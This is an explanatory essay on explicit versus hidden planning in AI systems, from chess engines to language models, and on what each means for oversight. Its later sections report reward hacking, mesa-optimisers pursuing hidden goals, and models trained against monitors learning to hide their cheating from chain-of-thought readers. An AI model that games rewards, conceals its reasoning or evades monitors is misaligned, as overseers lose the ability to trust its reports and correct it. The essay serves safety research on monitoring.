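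One copy of the model learned to name the best move immediately, and another learned to write the best line of play, four to six half-moves long, followed by the resulting change in the position's value. After reinforcement learning, both answered about equally well. However, the copy trained on single moves often gave a good final move that didn't follow from its written reasoning, while the copy trained on whole lines mostly kept the two consistent.

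Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first copy had strong internal chess judgement but expressed it poorly, so it may have been justifying a move it had already chosen. The researchers tested only one base model and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning matched the move, so the result may not hold generally. Their best model also played badly in full games against o3.

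They also trained the model on alpha-beta searches written out in prose, which made it worse. After a short training run, a small test model could predict 71% of the words and symbols in this data with more than 99.5% confidence, compared with 24% for the lines of play. Most of the text was stock phrases that taught it nothing about chess. MAV's trees were mainly boards, moves and scores, which may explain why written search helped MAV and not this model. MAV could also judge positions accurately before it learned to search.

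QUEEN, a model from Princeton University, separates chess judgement from language even more clearly. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen connect a small language model to a network from Leela. The language model reads the network's activations, then writes a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports ratings of 2987 for the Leela network alone, 2697 for QUEEN and 514 for the language model alone, which lost all 32 of its games.

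QUEEN's strength therefore comes from a network that produces no text, and passing that network's output through the language model lowered playing strength by 290 points. An explanation can still help a chess student, but a strong move with a sensible explanation isn't evidence that writing the explanation produced the move.

### What carries over from board games

An AI agent that writes software or runs a business could plan in several ways:

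- **Outside search:** a separate program stores possible courses of action and calls the model to propose and judge them, as in MAV's external search.
- **Written reasoning:** the model works through the options in its chain of thought.
- **Planning inside the network:** the model computes future steps in its activations and writes only what it will do next.

Results from game programs favour some kind of explicit search. AlphaGo Zero, Leela, Ataraxos and MAV all played better with search than their networks did alone, though the gains varied widely. Language models also do better on multi-step problems when they write down intermediate results, and developers have built on this by training models to reason at length.

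Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) add a theoretical argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Some problems need many steps in sequence, however much work a computer can do in parallel. Under widely believed conjectures, these include a general form of planning in which actions lead to new situations with known probabilities. A network with a fixed number of layers should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't predict the size at which a particular network will fail.

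The main objection is that search is effective in board games because the result of each move can be predicted accurately, and most work is less predictable. A chess program can compute exactly what position follows each move. MAV had to learn to predict the next position, but it was right 99.6% of the time even for randomly generated positions. An agent predicting how a customer or a market will react would be much less accurate. If it were right 95% of the time at each step, all the predictions in a ten-step plan would be right only about 60% of the time.

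A chess engine can also try out moves quickly and undo them. If a software agent needs ten minutes to run its tests after each change, running them 2,000 times in sequence would take about two weeks. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Search also needs a reliable way to score candidates. Schultz and colleagues say it is still an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation. Scoring is easier in software and mathematics, where tests can check code and proof checkers can verify proofs. If an agent solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then 20 attempts will include at least one solution about 99% of the time, and a checker can pick it out. Without a checker, the agent has to choose among 20 answers, of which about 16 are wrong, using the same judgement that produced them.

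Another objection is that agents may not need to search when they act, even where they could. Training can teach a network much of what search finds, as in Hex and chess, and the networks that played Sokoban and chess had themselves learned to do some look-ahead.

If poor simulation is the main obstacle to outside search, its use should spread as models get better at predicting the results of actions. Search should instead add less and less to better models if training absorbs its benefit. In chess, MAV learned the rules well enough for search to work, and search still helped a model that had learned from Stockfish's evaluations. This is some evidence against the view that training absorbs the benefit, but only in a game with a clear result.

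### How much models work out without writing

If models could do long chains of reasoning inside the network, written reasoning would matter less. Researchers test this by asking questions that combine several facts and requiring an immediate answer. One such question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that he died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon, without writing down the first step.

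Early results were mixed, partly because a model might have seen both facts together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this by teaching models, including GPT-4o, invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

Newer models do better with familiar facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports these results:

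| Model | Two facts combined | Three facts combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5, so this ability doesn't improve with every release. Adding a third fact cut Gemini's success rate by 43%. If each further fact cut it by the same proportion, the rate would be about 11% with five facts. A written chain of thought would let the model handle the facts one at a time. Tests with familiar facts rule out shortcuts less firmly than tests with invented ones, so these figures may overstate how much the models work out.

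Another way to measure hidden reasoning is by task length. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt gives models easy mathematics problems with no chain of thought and estimates how long a person would take on problems that the model solves half the time. The evaluation organisation METR uses the same scale for agents that can reason and use tools. But mathematics problems that take a person equally long can differ in how many steps must happen in order, so a longer time doesn't necessarily mean a longer hidden plan.

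Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculate a limit from the network's design. They break its computation into operations with at most two inputs and count the operations in the longest chain. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because four pairs can be added at once, then two, then one. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest such chain between points that people can read, such as the words in its chain of thought.

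Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the network stores for each token (a word or part of a word), and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, 8,192 values per token and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Storing ten times as many values per token would raise the depth only to 6,120, while doubling the number of layers would double it.

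Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that depth had grown slowly in models with public weights. None of those that reason in text had a depth above 17,000, and the researchers would be surprised if any private model had more than twice that. If they are right, the gains in combining facts probably came mostly from training networks to use a similar depth better. Depth limits how many steps a network can take in order, but a network may not have learned to use all of them.

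### Reasoning in hidden states

This limit depends on the model turning its work into words at each step. A standard transformer chooses a token and feeds it back into the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Later steps can still use stored activations from earlier ones, but results from the top layers can return to the lower layers only through the chosen token.

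Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, removed this restriction by feeding the model's whole top-layer state, a list of numbers, back into the first layer along with each token. The model can therefore continue a calculation without putting it into words, much as the Sokoban agent carried its internal state from one move to the next. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

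Training is harder because the model can no longer process every position in a text at once. Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback by running the whole text through the network two or three times, and did this only late in training. When they used at most two passes, the model became unstable over longer runs. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this.

Their models, with 1 billion weights, matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Their models also often wrote shorter reasoning, as expected if some of the computation had moved into the hidden state. But a gain at this small size may not carry over to the largest models.

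Wang and colleagues say that their design adds no depth in the usual sense, since a standard model can also take more steps by writing more tokens. Sheffield and colleagues measure opaque depth, which counts only the steps that people can't read, and by that measure the design adds much more. A model with a depth of 5,160 that passes its hidden state through 1,000 tokens has an opaque depth of about 5 million.

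DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, is harder to classify because its opaque depth depends on whether people can interpret the intermediate rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated an opaque depth of up to 608,016 if people can't interpret them, and 23,571 if they can. These figures are 28.6 and 1.1 times the 21,235 calculated for the corresponding standard model.

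A developer can also increase depth by running the same layers several times before producing each token. According to Sheffield and colleagues, some reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would rule out long chains of hidden states like those in the full-bandwidth design. Still, doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the recent rate.

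### Where agents are likely to plan

In the near future, models will most likely make long plans in written reasoning. It lets a model take more steps than a single pass allows, and it doesn't require an exact simulator or a separate scoring program. The sharp drop from two facts to three suggests that current models still need written reasoning. But chess shows that a model can write a plan and choose its action some other way, so long reasoning doesn't prove that a model is planning explicitly.

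Search outside the model has the best experimental support, but mostly in games. It should be most useful for code and proofs, where an agent can easily test many attempts and recognise a good one. For negotiation or management, a larger search tree could just multiply the model's errors about how people will respond. Agents might search outside the model for some parts of a job and rely on written reasoning for the rest.

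Networks already plan internally over short distances, and this probably contributes to the other two kinds of planning. Leela's network, which was trained only on chess, looked ahead about seven half-moves. The evidence that general models could plan much further this way comes from small experiments and calculations of depth. If hidden-state feedback works as well in large models as in small ones, developers will have a commercial reason to adopt it, because models that write less reasoning cost less to run.

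## What explicit and hidden planning mean for oversight

Before approving an AI system's plan, a person would want to know what the system is about to do, what it predicts will follow, and why it chose this plan over the alternatives. An engine with explicit search shows the first two and part of the third in its ordinary output.

### What an engine's output explains

As an engine searches, it prints the moves it predicts for both sides and an evaluation of the position they lead to. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from AlphaZero. On White's 37th move, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1. Its predicted line continues for 14 more half-moves and ends with a knight moving from c5 to b3, where it attacks a black rook and uncovers an attack on the black queen. The output also shows how White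 would meet two other replies to the queen move, and it evaluates the position as better for White.

A strong player can replay these lines and test them with another engine. But they contain only about 25 positions, while AlphaZero examined some 60,000 a second in its 2018 matches. None of the lines starts with the rook capture, so the output doesn't show why AlphaZero rejected the move most people would play. It also includes no reason for the queen move. Schut and colleagues explain that White is regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board, but people had to work that out from the moves.

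The score of an alpha-beta engine like Stockfish is easier to trace, because it comes from a single position at the end of the expected line. In the two-move example that introduced minimax, move A was worth 3 because of the position after A1, and the reply B1 was enough to show why the program rejected B. In a real game, a small neural network scores that final position. Programmers could see how much of a score from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation came from king safety or weak pawns, but the network has no such terms to inspect.

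More search doesn't necessarily expose a mistake in the network's judgement. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions without detecting Leela's fortress, and KataGo keeps predicting a win while an attacker surrounds its stones.

### Teaching AlphaZero's judgement to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues also tested whether people could learn some of AlphaZero's judgement. They assumed that its network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. For each position, they took the line that AlphaZero's search had chosen and some lines it had rejected. They then looked for a list of weights **v** that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step:

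minimise ‖**v**‖₁, subject to **v** · **z**_t⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**_t⁻ for every step *t*.

**z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the network's activations along the chosen and rejected lines. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimising it keeps the number of activations involved small.

The researchers kept less than 2% of the resulting concepts as worth teaching. They wanted concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, and this test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games seemed to contain them too.

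Four grandmasters each solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The numbers of puzzles imply that the four together improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, a gain of a little over two standard errors if the puzzles are independent. However, the study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, and the new puzzles may have been easier.

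In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, to provoke a black pawn into advancing to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster missed all four of the first puzzles on this concept but solved two of the four new ones. Players didn't learn another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

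People can therefore probably learn some of a network's judgement from examples, even before anyone has put it into words. But these players were among the best in the world, and they studied only a few carefully selected concepts. In medicine or science, it would also be harder to check that the network's judgement was worth learning.

### When training produces a search

Researchers have found plans inside Sokoban and chess networks, but an overseer would also want to know what goal those plans serve. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Stockfish is an optimiser by design. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't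 search for ways to do so.

Training can in principle produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Its internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. If developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, the agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, since both would earn full reward. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that looks for red things would skilfully find its way to the furniture.

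Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training would favour such a search. Suppose training has a total effort *P* to spend, and the network will face *N* kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the network an internal search of power *x* uses up *f(x)* of the effort, and training spreads the rest over the *N* situations. The network can use its whole search in whichever situation it meets, so the total for each situation is

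(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, let *P* be 1,000 and *f(x)* be 10*x*²:

| Kinds of situation | Best search power | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Training can prepare a system for each kind of situation when there are only a few, so an internal search hardly helps. When there are many, performance depends almost entirely on the search. The model leaves out a lot, including similarity between situations, which would let training prepare for several at once.

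Hubinger and colleagues thought a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Later evidence supports this only in part, because Leela's network has learned to look ahead but the evidence that it does anything like minimax is weak. The Sokoban agent is a better example of a mismatched objective, since it tends to choose the route that connects first, although its reward depended on the number of steps.

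They suggested building the search in and training the network only to predict how well each outcome meets the objective. Developers could then set the goal directly, and the network would have less need for a search of its own. Leela's network was trained for use with MCTS and still learned to look ahead, so built-in search doesn't rule out hidden planning, though it may reduce it.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about an optimiser that understands the training objective but pursues it only as a means to a different goal. It would behave well throughout training, so its developers would have to look inside the network to discover that its goal was different.

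### Finding the search and redirecting it

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposes going further and changing the network's goal. Developers would find the network's internal concept of something people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then find its internal search and make that concept the search's goal. This assumes that networks form concepts similar to ours and contain a general search that accepts different goals. Wentworth acknowledges that someone still has to choose the right target, and that developers would probably have to repeat the procedure as training continued.

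One commenter on the proposal objected that an efficient search usually depends on knowledge specific to one goal. If Stockfish's programmers wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible instead of winning, they could keep the alpha-beta search, but its evaluation and endgame tables would be of little use. Similarly, AlphaZero used almost the same search for chess, shogi and Go but needed a separate network for each. Another commenter pointed out that a network might compare only ten plans. Most of its skill would then lie in coming up with those ten, so changing how it chose among them might not help much.

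Wentworth replied that some knowledge is useful for many goals. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance between two points helps in finding a route to any destination.

Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent take a different route by changing its activations, so people can edit at least some hidden plans. But the agent's goal was still to get the boxes onto their targets. Nobody has found a separate goal inside Leela's network that could be replaced with another, and its last layers often override a winning move that earlier layers had ranked first. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a network's concepts of what people care about may be too fuzzy to use as a goal.

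### Why people can read written reasoning

If a language model plans in its chain of thought, an overseer can start by reading that reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend an automated monitor that reads it and flags anything suspicious for blocking or review. Their large group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They note that models often state their intentions, for example by writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their work is scored.

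Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write out from reasoning that it tends to write out. A standard transformer can take only a limited number of steps in one pass, so it must use the text as working memory for any longer chain of reasoning. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

On easier tasks, the model could have acted without writing anything. Its written reasoning may still be informative, but it doesn't have to match what the network computed. The chess model that gave good moves unsupported by its written analysis probably chose them without relying on that analysis. A monitor finding nothing wrong is therefore much better evidence of safety on tasks that the model can't do without writing. Even on those tasks, the text may leave out part of the reasoning. Some dangerous actions may also need little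 reasoning.

Written reasoning could become less useful to overseers. Models trained heavily on results alone might drift from ordinary language. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which would shape what the model writes without necessarily changing what it does. Training the final answers to look good could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers. New designs could also do long calculations in hidden states, as the full-bandwidth transformer does.

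### Measuring what monitors can learn

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that a model's written reasoning should be judged by whether it lets an overseer identify particular things about the model's behaviour, such as whether an action will cause harm. The text doesn't need to be a complete record of the network's computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that take less work and that a language model can grade: whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning could score well on both and still omit the model's real reason for acting.

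OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 found that its reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. One test measured how often a model could control its reasoning text when instructed to. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's system card at length, gives the results for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Reasoning successfully controlled |
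|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

An overseer can trust this text more when the model has less control over it, but a high figure doesn't mean that the model hides anything in normal use.

Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra's time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning at about 30 minutes, while the commentary expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. The institute warned that some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability to greater capability, but the commentary argues that the drop is too large for that to be the only cause. If capability is the main cause, the problem will be harder to fix, because developers can reverse a bad training choice but won't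 want a less capable model.

When OpenAI asked Astra to solve an extra mathematics problem without being noticed, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra work. The monitor had instructions to look for an irrelevant mathematics task, which made detection easier. Monitors with access only to actions also worked better on Astra than on earlier models.

Developers may be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training helped models whether or not their monitorability had declined. The paper distinguishes three problems. The text may omit the relevant information, contain it in a form nobody can understand, or state it clearly but be misinterpreted by the monitor. A better monitor could fix the third problem and perhaps the second, but it can't recover information the text omits. How well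 the gains last through further training isn't yet known.

Developers who want to rely on monitoring also need to know what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would have to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe through single passes alone. If the half-hour estimate for Astra is right, this is becoming harder to show.

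### When training penalises the text

In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI penalised models during training whenever a monitor detected cheating. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some improvement in behaviour to keep the reasoning informative. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning damages monitorability, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

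Google measured how training on a model's written reasoning affected shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task. It analysed an existing run in which the training had put direct pressure on the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
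|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the training by the model's written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

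In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the mentions to stop in the other run. The comparable run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the effect could differ in size elsewhere.

### Comparing the kinds of planning

An agent may search with an outside program, reason in writing, or plan inside its network, and an overseer can examine different things in each case.

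| Kind of planning | What people can read | What people can check | What people can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside search | The options considered, the expected results and the scores | Whether each predicted result comes true | The options allowed and the length of the search; a new goal may need a new evaluation |
| Written reasoning | The steps the model writes | Whether the steps support the action, but not whether they are complete | The instructions, and the training, at the risk of making the text less informative |
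| Planning inside the network | Whatever probes can recover | Whether changing the activations changes the action | Some plans in small networks |

Search that runs outside the network gives an overseer the most to check. If a software agent predicts that a change will pass every test, anyone can check by running the tests. The advantage is smaller when a language model predicts how people will react, because an overseer can't confirm the prediction before the agent acts. A long search could also produce more branches than anyone could read, and the branches' scores would still come from a network's judgement.

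Written reasoning is easier to read than a large search tree, but harder to rely on. Planning inside the network is the hardest to oversee. The best results in detecting it come from Sokoban and selected chess puzzles, where researchers already knew which future moves to look for. In a general model, they would have to recognise a plan without knowing its subject in advance.

Developers can influence whether an overseer has to deal with explicit or hidden planning. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability scores and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the scores fall during training, a developer might return to an earlier version. A developer might also reject a design that moves reasoning into hidden states, or adopt it and explain the decision publicly. But Korbak and colleagues don't think developers should always protect written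 reasoning, because some ways of training it directly might make models much safer.
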